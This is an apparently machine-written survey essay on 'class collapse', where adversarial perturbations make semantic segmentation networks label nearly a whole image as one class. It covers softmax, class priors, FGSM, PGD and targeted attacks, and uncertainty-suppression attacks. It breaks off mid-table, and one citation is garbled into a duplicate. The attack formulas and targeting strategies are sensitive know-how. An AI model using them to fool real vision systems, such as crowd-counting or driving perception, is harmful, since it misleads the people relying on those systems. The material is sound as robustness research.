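# Class collapse in semantic segmentation under adversarial perturbation

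## Segmentation networks, adversarial perturbations and measures of uncertainty

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs but badly on those with an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixel values that an attacker computes to make the network err. Sometimes the perturbed network output for a street scene shows a single class across almost the entire image, covering roadway, houses, sky and pedestrians, rather than scattered errors such as patches of car in place of trees.

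*Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) reports that on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs, an attack called PGD often gave all the pixels of an image the same wrong class. In the other images, only a few pixels were misclassified. The paper mentions this pattern to explain PGD's poor average score and does not name the class. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) describes a milder form, in which a related attack left a few classes in the map instead of one.

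In class collapse, a segmentation network under attack assigns most pixels to one class, called the dominant class, including many pixels that had other labels on the clean image. The dominant class is not necessarily the most frequent class in the image or in the training data. "Class collapse" is a descriptive label, not an established term.

### From scores to labels

For each pixel and each class, a segmentation network computes a real number, the score or logit. The softmax function turns the scores $s_1,\dots,s_C$ of one pixel into probabilities that add up to 1:

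$$p(c) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}$$

Each pixel is labelled with its most probable class. Suppose there are three classes, road, car and person, and a pixel has the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the pixel is labelled road. The label map does not record the 0.33 probability assigned to the other two classes. If an attacker raises the car score by slightly more than 1, the label changes to car, although only the top two scores have swapped places.

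Each pixel has its own label, but the scores of different pixels depend on much the same input. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, from January 2026, *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026)

 describes how networks use neighbouring pixels and the meaning of the whole scene to smooth or correct the label at any one place. A perturbation therefore has to overcome that context, and once it does, it can move many labels together.

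Training fits the network's weights to images that people have labelled by hand. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy, averaged over the $N$ pixels of an image, where $y_z$ is the correct class of pixel $z$:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} -\log p_z(y_z)$$

The loss at the example pixel is 0.41 if the correct class is road and 2.41 if it is person. Training lowers the average per-pixel loss over the whole training set.

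### Large classes and the class prior

Averaging the loss over pixels gives every pixel the same weight, so a class counts in proportion to the area it covers. If a driving scene has 1,000 labelled pixels, of which 600 are road and 5 belong to a distant pedestrian, road supplies 600 terms of the loss and person 5. Rota Bulò, Neuhold and Kontschieder (2017), in *Loss Max-Pooling for Semantic Image Segmentation*, attribute a bias towards sky, building and road to this uniform weighting. They also list common remedies, such as weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency, and a network trained that way may not favour large classes as strongly.

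The class prior is the share of training pixels that belong to each class: 0.6 for road and 0.005 for person in the example. Its influence on the label follows from Bayes' theorem:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(c)$ is the prior and $p(x \mid c)$ measures how typical the observed pattern is of class $c$. The usual rule picks the class with the largest $p(c \mid x)$, which includes the prior, as *MetaFusion* (2019) explains. The maximum likelihood rule divides the prior out. Suppose a pixel has probability 0.6 for road and 0.1 for person, and the priors are 0.6 and 0.005. The usual rule picks road. Dividing by the priors gives 1 for road and 20 for person, so the maximum likelihood rule picks person.

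On clean images, the choice of rule matters less than this example suggests. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) compares the two rules and finds that they give the same label at most pixels, because the network is confident there. They differ mainly at the borders between classes, where the usual rule favors the more frequent class. Reversion to the class prior is the idea that a network deprived of usable evidence falls back on training frequencies. This extends the finding from unattacked images to attacked ones, so it needs separate evidence.

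Most of the experiments use three datasets. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced Cityscapes, which has 5,000 finely labelled street images, 2,975 of them for training, and 19 classes that count in the evaluation. PASCAL VOC 2012 has varied photographs from the internet and 21 classes, including a catch-all background. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) describes ADE20K, whose benchmark uses the 150 categories that cover the most pixels, of which 35 are "stuff" such as wall, sky and road and 115 are discrete objects.

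VOC is a special case because of its background class. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) reports that 74 percent of VOC's validation pixels are background, though a validation figure only approximates the prior. The networks examined in the paper learned background as a regular class, so their predictions can collapse to it. Cityscapes training excludes pixels marked "void", so the collapsed prediction for a street scene has to be a real class.

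A prior can also depend on position, since sky is common at the top of a street image and rare at the bottom. Cordts and colleagues tested a predictor that ignores the image and returns the most frequent training label at each location, and it reached only about 10 percent on their main score. An attacked network that fell back on position-dependent frequencies would thus produce a crude street layout with several classes rather than a uniform map.

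### Attacks and the perturbation budget

These attacks assume full access to the network. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss that the network was trained to lower. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make to any input value. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8/255 a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Halmosi and colleagues call this budget general practice. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tried budgets from 0.25 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale and found the perturbation conspicuous at 32.

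The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ tells the attacker whether the loss rises when an input value goes up or down, and the method moves each value by ε in the direction that raises it. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

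$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clip function sets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. With a step size of 1 and ε = 8, the usual number of steps is ten. Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the same update but starts from a random point within the budget, as in the formula in *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Maag, Resner and Fischer describe PGD differently, with steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which procedure a study used.

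The perturbation budget in the opening example is also uncertain. Maag and Fischer give ε = 1, a step of 1/30 and 40 iterations for PGD, and ε = 4, 8 and 16 with a step of 1 for I-FGSM, but they don't state a scale for the PGD values. If the PGD values apply to colour values between 0 and 1, the budget permits any change, and a uniform map would be much less surprising than if each colour value could change by only 1/255.

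Very small perturbations can make a network misclassify nearly every pixel. Arnab and colleagues had found networks that still scored about 50 percent at 1/255. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, used a stronger attack that searches for the smallest sufficient perturbation. On Cityscapes, it reduced a standard network's score to 2.1 percent at 0.55/255.

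All the formulas above describe untargeted attacks, which seek any wrong label for each pixel. A targeted attack seeks labels that the attacker has chosen, and it reverses the sign in order to lower the loss for those labels:

$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y^{target})\big)$$

The target may be the least likely class at each pixel, the segmentation of another photograph, or one class for the whole image. In the last case, a collapsed map is the attacker's goal. The untargeted loss does not specify which wrong class to produce, so a collapse under it needs to be explained.

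### Uncertainty at a pixel

Pixel entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes:

$$E = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. The example pixel, with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, has an entropy of 0.83. Maag, Resner and Fischer divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of classes, so the maximum becomes 1 and the example pixel's value becomes 0.76. Their earlier formula omits this division, so entropies from different papers can be compared only after checking whether each paper includes it.

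The probability margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. Here it is 0.42, computed from the unrounded values of 0.67 and 0.24. A small margin means high uncertainty, but margin and entropy can rank pixels differently. A pixel with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a margin of 0 and a scaled entropy of 0.63, while one with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a margin of 0.1 and a scaled entropy of 0.99. The first pixel is therefore more uncertain by margin but less uncertain by entropy.

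Neither number measures how much the image must change before the label does. For a linear model, Maag and Fischer write the distance to the boundary between two classes as the difference in their probabilities divided by the length of that difference's gradient. A pixel with a wide margin may therefore flip easily if its probabilities change sharply with the input. Uncertainty does seem to matter at the extreme, since *Erosion Attack* reports that attacking pixels with a confidence of 1 has minimal effect.

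Entropy and margin also fail to separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous data, such as a blurred border where road meets pavement, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, which may have been trained on too few examples of similar scenes. Comparing several networks can help distinguish the two. If two networks both give a pixel 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement, both predictions indicate that the pixel is ambiguous. If one gives 0.99 for road and the other 0.99 for pavement, the average is again 0.5 for each class, with the same entropy of 0.69, but each network alone has an entropy of only 0.06, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) examines both kinds of uncertainty at each pixel of attacked segmentations. Most attack studies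 use one softmax output from a single network, which is not enough to distinguish them.

### Scores for an attack, and a measure of collapse

The attack pixel success rate (APSR) is the share of pixels whose predicted label is wrong after the attack. Rony and colleagues compute it over labelled pixels only. It includes errors that the network made before the attack, so a network with 93 percent accuracy on clean images starts with an APSR of 7 percent. Gu and colleagues use the same kind of count because the average loss can mislead, since it can rise on pixels that are already misclassified without adding any new errors.

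Mean intersection over union (mIoU) compares regions. For one class,

$$IoU = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels that rightly carry the label, $FP$ those that wrongly carry it and $FN$ those that should carry it and do not. The mean over classes is the mIoU. Rony and colleagues object that it favours small regions, while Cordts and colleagues find IoU biased towards large objects. Both are right. A rare class has as much weight in the mean as a common one, but within a class the large objects supply most of the pixels.

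A ten-pixel image illustrates what these scores do not measure. Seven pixels are road, two are car and one is person, and the network labels all of them correctly before the attack. The mIoU is the average IoU over these three classes.

| Labels after the attack | APSR | mIoU | Share of largest predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Person pixel becomes road | 10% | 63% | 80% |
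| All road | 30% | 23% | 100% |
| All car | 80% | 7% | 100% |
| All sky | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All wrong: 4 car, 3 person, 3 road | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The last two rows have identical scores, but only one is a collapse. Rony and colleagues show a real example similar to the mixed case, a VOC image with more than 99 percent of its pixels wrong whose attacked map still contains television monitor, person and chair. The all-road row is a complete collapse, but its APSR is low because most of the image was already road. Rony and colleagues count an attack as successful only when at least 99 percent of the pixels are wrong. Under that rule, an untargeted attack cannot succeed by turning everything into a class that truly covers more than 1 percent of the image, so these successes are poor evidence on whether predictions tend to collapse into frequent classes.

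A direct measure is the share of pixels held by the largest predicted class:

$$S(x) = \max_{c} \frac{\text{number of pixels with predicted label } c}{N}$$

Under collapse, $S$ rises from its clean value $S(x)$ to nearly 1 on the attacked image. The clean value is needed for comparison because a share of 80 percent is drastic for a crowded crossing but ordinary for a bird against the sky. The clean share of the class that dominates the attacked map is also useful. If an attack relabels all the road as building and leaves the rest alone, $S$ may hardly move, even though building has gone from a small share to most of the image.

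No agreed threshold separates collapse from lesser damage, and any cut-off has to account for how much of the image the dominant class already covers before the attack. Halmosi and colleagues show attacks on VOC images that completely remove small birds from the predicted map. If background covered 95 percent of such an image before the attack, the attacked map is entirely background, but only 5 percent of pixels have changed label.

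## Theoretical reasons for one class to win

Since the untargeted loss does not favour any particular wrong class, which class wins must depend on the network or the image. Training may have left the network with a default class, many pixels may share the same second-choice class, or the pixels around a large region may be given that region's label. These explanations are based on general results about classifiers and attacks rather than studies of collapse, so applying them to collapse is an inference.

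### Reversion to the class prior

For a network trained optimally with cross-entropy, according to *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023), the softmax probability of class $c$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$, as in Bayes' theorem. An exponent $t$ on the likelihood $p(x \mid c)$ then gives a simple model of an attack that destroys evidence:

$$p_t(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)^t\,p(c)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)^t\,p(k)}$$

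At $t = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. As $t$ falls, the pattern in the image has less influence, and at $t = 0$ only the prior is left.

Suppose a dataset has four classes, with priors of 0.6 for road, 0.25 for building, 0.1 for car and 0.05 for person. If the evidence at a car pixel favours car 20 to 1 over every other class, car has a weight of 20 × 0.1 = 2, and the other classes have weights equal to their priors. Normalised, these weights give car a probability of 0.69 and road 0.21. Weakening the evidence from 20 to $20^t$, with $t$ below 1, reduces the weight of car to $20^t \times 0.1$ but leaves road at 0.6. Road becomes the most probable class once $20^t$ drops below 6, at $t = \ln 6 / \ln 20$, or about 0.60. A car pixel with evidence of 1000 to 1 starts at a probability of 0.99 and keeps its label until $t$ falls to about 0.26.

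| True class | Evidence for it | Probability at $t = 1$ | Switches to road at $t$ of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Car | 20 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Building | 20 to 1 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Car | 1000 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Road | 20 to 1 | 0.97 | never |

Uncertain pixels therefore change class first. Pixels from rarer classes also change sooner. With the same evidence, a person pixel changes well before a building pixel because its label depends more on what the image shows.

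As the last row shows, road pixels keep their label however weak the evidence becomes, which limits what this process can do. In an image whose class shares match the priors, a complete reversion leaves 60 percent of the pixels correct, so the APSR is 40 percent.

Reversion also predicts that the network will be uncertain about the collapsed map. At $t = 0$ every pixel has the entropy of the prior, which is 1.03 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms) out of a possible 1.39. The entropy of the car pixel with evidence of 1000 to 1 starts at 0.06 nats, reaches 1.15 where road overtakes car, and ends at 1.03. The collapsed map is road throughout, but the network gives road a probability of only 0.6 at each pixel. For PASCAL VOC, where background covers about 74 percent of the validation pixels, reversion predicts a map that is all background, with a confidence of about 0.74.

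Reversion to frequent classes requires more than a general loss of confidence. If an attack multiplied all of a pixel's scores by 0.1, the probabilities would become nearly equal, but the ranking would stay the same, so no label would change. For labels to revert, the part of the score that comes from the image has to shrink while the part that comes from class frequencies remains. Whether this happens in real networks has to be tested experimentally.

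### The optimal constant solution

The closest evidence comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They studied what networks predict for inputs unlike their training data, and compared the predictions with the best output that ignores the input altogether. They call this output the optimal constant solution:

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L(f, y_i)$$

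If a classifier predicts the same class probabilities $q$ for every input, its average cross-entropy loss is $-\sum_c p(c)\log q(c)$, which is smallest when $q$ equals the class frequencies $p$. The hypothesis is that predictions drift towards this optimal constant solution, the class prior, as inputs move further from the training distribution.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. The shifted inputs included noisy and blurred photographs, sketches of familiar object classes, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other customers. To measure each shift, they trained a small classifier to tell shifted inputs from training inputs. The classifier scores 0.5 when it can't distinguish the two and 1 when it separates them perfectly. They then measured how far the network's outputs lay from the optimal constant solution. This distance shrank as the shift grew, both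 for convolutional networks and transformers and across three loss functions.

Kang and colleagues propose a mechanism with two parts. First, the biases come to dominate the output for unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a constant, the bias. Features of familiar inputs lie mostly in the few directions to which the weights respond. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so the product is smaller, and the loss compounds from layer to layer. Second, the biases encode something close to the optimal constant solution. When Kang and colleagues computed the output that a late layer would produce from its constants alone, it closely matched that solution. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) offers the explanation that networks learn the average output early in training,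 before they learn to use the input, and that the bias terms drive this stage.

It is unclear how far this carries over to segmentation. None of the tasks was segmentation, and some of the datasets cannot be used to test whether a frequent class wins. CIFAR-10, for example, has the same number of images in each class, so its optimal constant solution is uniform. Class frequencies in segmentation are far more uneven. In the street-scene training set of *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, drivable surface covers 1.5 billion pixels and persons cover 13 million.

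According to Kang and colleagues' theory for a simplified two-class network, the final bias depends on the training examples nearest the decision boundary. It reflects the overall class frequencies only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set. In segmentation, these hard examples tend to lie along object borders, and small objects have a lot of border for their area. A segmentation network's default might therefore favour road and sky less than their pixel counts suggest.

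Kang and colleagues ran only one test with adversarial inputs, an FGSM attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, and the results went against their hypothesis. The attacked digits were easier to distinguish from the training data than clean ones were, yet the outputs lay farther from the optimal constant solution, and the features were larger at every layer, not smaller as the hypothesis predicts. They suggest that the attack aligns the features more closely with the weights. There was also a non-adversarial exception. On a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, impulse noise (isolated corrupted pixels) enlarged the features and raised the predicted ages, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as evidence of wrinkles.

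The most recent discussion of the hypothesis, *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), considers when it should hold, given the well-known tendency of networks to extrapolate without bound. Rocha and colleagues expect convergence to a constant where a softmax confines the output, normalisation layers limit the activations and the input has many dimensions, and divergence where a network without normalisation predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs. A typical segmentation network meets all three conditions for convergence. But a bounded output need not revert to the prior, since a softmax can also assign 0.999 to a wrong class, and the paper cites a proof that common networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their data. The argument also concerns distant inputs, whereas an attacked photograph may differ from the original by no more than 8/255 in any colour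 value. It is therefore compatible with reversion in segmentation networks but gives no reason to expect it under attack.

### Removing evidence and adding it

The digit experiment illustrates the main objection to reversion, which is that an attack may add evidence for a wrong class, not just remove evidence for the right one. In the four-class example, complete reversion gives a loss of 2.30 for a car pixel and 0.51 for a road pixel, and the average over an image with typical class shares is 1.03. If the attack instead drives the probability of the correct class down to 0.001, the loss is 6.91. An attack that increases the loss should therefore continue past the prior if its budget allows.

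Studies of perturbations also find that they carry content. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) concludes that universal perturbations contain features that do not depend on the image, and that the image acts like noise relative to them. Perturbations computed for a single image look more like noise on their own, but they interact with the image to form adversarial features. The exponent $t$ does not represent the features that the network receives in either case.

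Reversion is also hard to test without knowing which class is the default. The raw pixel count is the right guide only for unweighted training. If each class $c$ has a weight $w_c$ in the loss, the best constant output minimises $-\sum_c w_c\,p(c)\log q(c)$, and the solution is

$$q(c) = \frac{w_c\,p(c)}{\sum_k w_k\,p(k)}$$

The effective prior depends on how the training loss weights the classes as well as on how often they occur. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* describes how SegNet, an early segmentation network, used weights inversely proportional to class frequency. In the four-class example, such weights make the effective prior 0.25 for every class. Reversion to this prior would produce a four-way tie, with the maximum entropy of 1.39 nats, and small accidents of training would decide the labels. A milder weighting, by the inverse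 square root of the frequency, would leave road at 0.43 and building at 0.28. Even without weights, a network that has learned its task imperfectly can have an effective prior that differs from the class frequencies, so *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the prior from the network's own predictions. A study that compares the dominant class only with training frequencies may miss reversion or find it where there is none.

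The default prediction can also vary across the image. The network in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* uses up to two thirds of the image to predict each pixel, so the image border affects nearly every prediction and provides a clue to the pixel's position. Such a network could therefore revert to the class frequencies at each position and produce a crude layout instead of predicting one class everywhere.

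### A shared runner-up class

A different explanation starts from the direction in which an untargeted attack pushes the scores. Written in terms of the scores $s$, the cross-entropy of a pixel with correct class $y$ is

$$L = -s_y + \log\sum_k e^{s_k}$$

and its derivative with respect to the score of class $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - 1 & \text{if } j = y \\ p_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

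To raise the loss, an untargeted attack lowers the correct class's score and raises every wrong class's score in proportion to its current probability. The most probable wrong class is raised the most, so the gradient is biased towards a particular class even though the attacker specified no target.

The effect reinforces itself. For example, a road pixel might start with scores of 2 for road, 1 for car and 0 for person, and each step might add twice the gradient to those scores.

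| Step | Road | Car | Person | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The probability of car starts at less than three times that of person and ends at about thirty times. Entropy rises while road and car compete, then falls well below its starting value. Unlike reversion, this process can end in a confident collapse.

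Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, made the same point about whole-image classifiers and called the favoured wrong classes virtual targets. When they attacked a standard classifier with PGD, it labelled more than 40 percent of the dog images as cats, although eight other wrong labels were possible. Their formula for the gradient omits the term that lowers the correct class's score. That term is as large as all the others combined, but it does not change the ranking among the wrong classes, so their conclusion still holds.

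Attacks often change the label to the runner-up, the class that ranked second in the clean prediction, but not always. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, attacked classifiers of 365 kinds of scene and checked how the new label had ranked in the clean prediction. On a ResNet-50 network, 41 percent of successful FGSM attacks changed the label to the runner-up, and 74 percent changed it to a class ranked second to fifth. A uniform choice among the 364 wrong classes would pick the runner-up 0.3 percent of the time. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, changed the label to the runner-up in 66 percent of cases. When Li and colleagues required the attack to reach a high probability for its new class, the original label became harder to infer from the new one. They believe that the attack then ends on a class for which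 it can reach that probability, instead of the usual runner-up. The clean runner-up may therefore predict the label just after the first change better than the label at the end of a long attack.

Segmentation adds a step that a whole-image classifier lacks, because one perturbation has to serve all the pixels. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, write the gradient on the image as a sum over pixels $a$ and classes $k$:

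$$\nabla_x \sum_a L_a = \sum_a \sum_k \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial s_{ak}}\,\nabla_x s_{ak}$$

Suppose, as a simplification, that the same change to the image raises the score of a class by the same amount at every pixel. The push on class $k$ is then the sum of its derivatives over the image:

$$G_k = \sum_a p_{ak} - N_k$$

where $N_k$ is the number of pixels that truly belong to the class. Consider a scene of 1,000 pixels. At 600 road pixels the network gives 0.80 to road, 0.15 to pavement and 0.05 to car. At 300 building pixels it gives 0.80 to building and 0.10 each to pavement and vegetation. At 100 sky pixels it gives 0.90 to sky and 0.10 to building. The push is +120 for pavement, +30 for car, +30 for vegetation, −10 for sky, −50 for building and −120 for road. Pavement wins by a wide margin, although the scene contains none.

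This is the opposite of the prediction from reversion. The class that fills the image starts with the strongest push against it, because most of its pixels are correct and the attack is designed to change them. A class that is absent from the image can only gain, and it gains most if it resembles the largest regions. Once some pixels are labelled pavement, their high pavement probabilities enter the sum and increase the push towards pavement everywhere. How well this works depends on how far the simplifying assumption holds, since raising the pavement score on a road may require a different pattern from raising it on a wall.

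Pixels that share a runner-up class should therefore move toward it together, starting with those where it is a close second. Confident pixels contribute very little gradient. At a correct-class probability of 0.99, the derivatives are at most 0.01 in size, so these pixels move mainly when a perturbation shaped by other pixels also affects them. Like reversion, this explanation predicts that uncertain pixels change early. Unlike reversion, it also predicts that, of two equally uncertain pixels, the one whose runner-up is common in the rest of the image should change first.

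Cross-entropy also explains why the winning class can become so confident. Croce and colleagues prove that the length of the gradient on a pixel's $K$ scores satisfies

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \lVert\nabla_s L\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

Both limits grow as the probability $p_y$ of the correct class falls. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the gradient has a length between 0.10 and 0.33 when $p_y$ is 0.9, and between 1.02 and 1.40 when $p_y$ is 0.01. A pixel that the attack has already misclassified therefore contributes a gradient at least three times as long to the next step as one that is still safely correct. The attack keeps deepening errors it has already made, which may be wasteful for an attacker but would turn a majority label into one predicted with high confidence.

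*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) alters this balance with a loss that multiplies the cross-entropy gradient with respect to $p_y$ by $p_y^{1-q}$, where the attacker sets $q$. When $q$ is below 1, confidently wrong pixels have less influence, and a lower bound on the gradient peaks at a correct-class probability of $(1-q)/(2-q)$, which is 0.67 for $q = -1$ and 0.80 for $q = -3$. The attack starts with a negative $q$ to work on confidently correct pixels early, then raises $q$ towards 1, which gives ordinary cross-entropy, by the end.

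The order in which pixels change therefore depends on the attack as well as the network, and so does the final entropy. Maag and Fischer tried a variant that ignores any pixel once the network gives it a wrong label with a probability of at least 75 percent. Under that rule, only the side effects of attacking other pixels can push a misclassified pixel beyond 75 percent. A collapse that stays fairly uncertain under such a loss would be weak evidence for reversion, because the loss does not reward confidence above that threshold.

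### Spatial context

The remaining explanation is that the label of one pixel can depend on the features of others. Some segmentation networks pool features over the whole image or compute weighted sums of the features at all positions. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) tests how far labels depend on context by removing one object from a photograph and checking whether the labels of the others change. A perturbation in one part of an image can also change labels elsewhere. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) changes the labels of objects by altering distant parts of the picture.

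A small calculation shows how this could favour a large region. Let 80 percent of the pixels be road and 20 percent car, and let the local evidence be +1 at each road pixel and −1 at each car pixel. The average over the image is +0.6. If the network combines three quarters of the local evidence with one quarter of the average, road pixels score +0.9 and car pixels −0.6, so the minority class has a smaller margin even before the perturbation. Now let the perturbation weaken the local evidence to a fraction $t$ of its original value while its effects on the average cancel out. Car pixels then score $-0.75t + 0.15$ and are classified as road once $t$ falls below 0.2. Road pixels score $0.75t + 0.15$ and remain road. Road would win here even if it were the rarest class in the training data, because the calculation depends only on its share of this image.

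*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* gives a verbal argument that a network should be easier to mislead towards a class that fills most of an image than towards a less common one, because a pixel inside a region of one class correlates strongly with that class. The paper offers this as a reason for targeting the largest class, and adds that this choice leaves the fewest pixels to change. Success with such a target would therefore not by itself show that the surrounding context was the cause.

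An untargeted attack also tries to change the predictions for the large region, which is a problem for the context explanation as it is for reversion. Context could still amplify the collapse. If the attack first changes the road's label to pavement, because pavement is the common runner-up, the surroundings of every car and pedestrian are classified as pavement, and the network may then label those objects pavement too. The dominant class would then be the largest region's label after the attack, which may differ from its original label.

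On this account, the change should spread from the large region and reach small objects and the pixels along the region's edge early. An uncertain pixel in the middle of another large object would change later than its confidence suggests. The prediction for entropy is weaker, because in the calculation above every pixel ends at +0.15 when $t$ reaches 0, which is a low-confidence prediction of road. But uncertainty on clean images concentrates along object borders, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* attributes this to the abrupt change of label there. A uniform map has no such changes, so entropy should at least fall where the borders used to be.

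### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Winning class | Entropy after collapse | Pixels that change early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion to the class prior | Largest effective prior, whatever the image shows | That of the prior, usually high | Uncertain pixels and rare classes |
| Shared runner-up | Wrong class with the most support across the image | Low if the attack keeps pushing misclassified pixels | Pixels where that class is a close second |
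| Spatial context | Label of the largest region, before or during the attack | Lower along former borders, otherwise open | Small objects and the edges of the large region |

These explanations are easiest to tell apart on unusual images, such as a VOC photograph mostly filled by a bird. Reversion predicts that the bird turns into background, with a confidence near 0.74. Context predicts that the bird's label spreads over the little background there is. If the network ranks aeroplane second on most of the bird's pixels, the runner-up explanation predicts that the bird turns into aeroplane, possibly with very high confidence.

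Ordinary street scenes are much less informative, because the explanations tend to predict the same winner. Road is frequent in training and usually covers a large region. Its frequency also makes it a common runner-up, because the prior is part of every posterior probability. For the car pixel with evidence of 20 to 1, the network gives road 0.21 and building 0.09 before any attack, so an untargeted step raises the road score about 2.4 times as fast as the building score. Both reversion and the runner-up explanation therefore predict that the pixel will collapse into road. Only the confidence would distinguish them, because reversion leaves road at 0.6, while a continued attack on the scores can push it close to 1.

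## Attacks that aim the whole image at one class

An attacker who wants a uniform label map can make one class the target at every pixel. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) notes that a method for steering a single pixel towards a chosen class extends easily to a whole image. Other attackers choose a complete scene as the target, as in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017). With one class $c$ as the target, the attacker lowers the loss

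$$L_c = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} \log p_z(c)$$

At each pixel, a targeted attack with cross-entropy raises the score of the target class $c$ in proportion to $1 - p(c)$ and lowers every other score in proportion to its own probability. Suppose a network gives a pixel a probability of 0.99 for bird and 0.01 for background, and the attacker wants background. The gradient on the pixel's scores has a length of 1.40, against 0.014 for an untargeted attack on the same pixel. Once background reaches 0.99, the targeted gradient shrinks to 0.014, and pixels not yet classified as background dominate the next step. An untargeted attack with cross-entropy instead has its largest gradients at pixels that are already wrong. A targeted attack may therefore change more pixels, whichever class the attacker picks, simply because its loss gives more weight to pixels that have not yet changed.

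### The Uniform Segmentation Target attack

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Ledda, Angioni and colleagues use this loss to make the network appear certain, whether or not its labels are correct. One of their examples is a system that counts people in a crowd for the police. If an attacker suppresses the reported uncertainty, officers may trust a count made in bad light.

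Their network uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so repeated passes over one image give different predictions. The variance between passes measures epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the prediction serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues first tried to minimise the variance directly, but found it hard to reduce the uncertainty along the edges of objects. They therefore designed the Uniform Segmentation Target attack, which aims for a map without edges:

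$$\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{z} \log p_z(c \mid x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p < \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation. As a rule of thumb, $c$ is the class with the most pixels in the predicted map, because this leaves the fewest pixels to change and should benefit from spatial context. The most common class in the image under attack may differ from the most common class in the training data, but on PASCAL VOC both are usually background.

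The experiment used a fully convolutional network, an early type of segmentation network, trained on VOC. Ledda and colleagues added dropout at a rate of 0.1 after training. They ran PGD for 100 iterations with ε = 2/255 and a step of 0.001. If colour values range from 0 to 1, a value can change by the full ε in eight steps. Each attack used 20 dropout passes, and the final measurement used 100.

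| Attack | Aim | Effect on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
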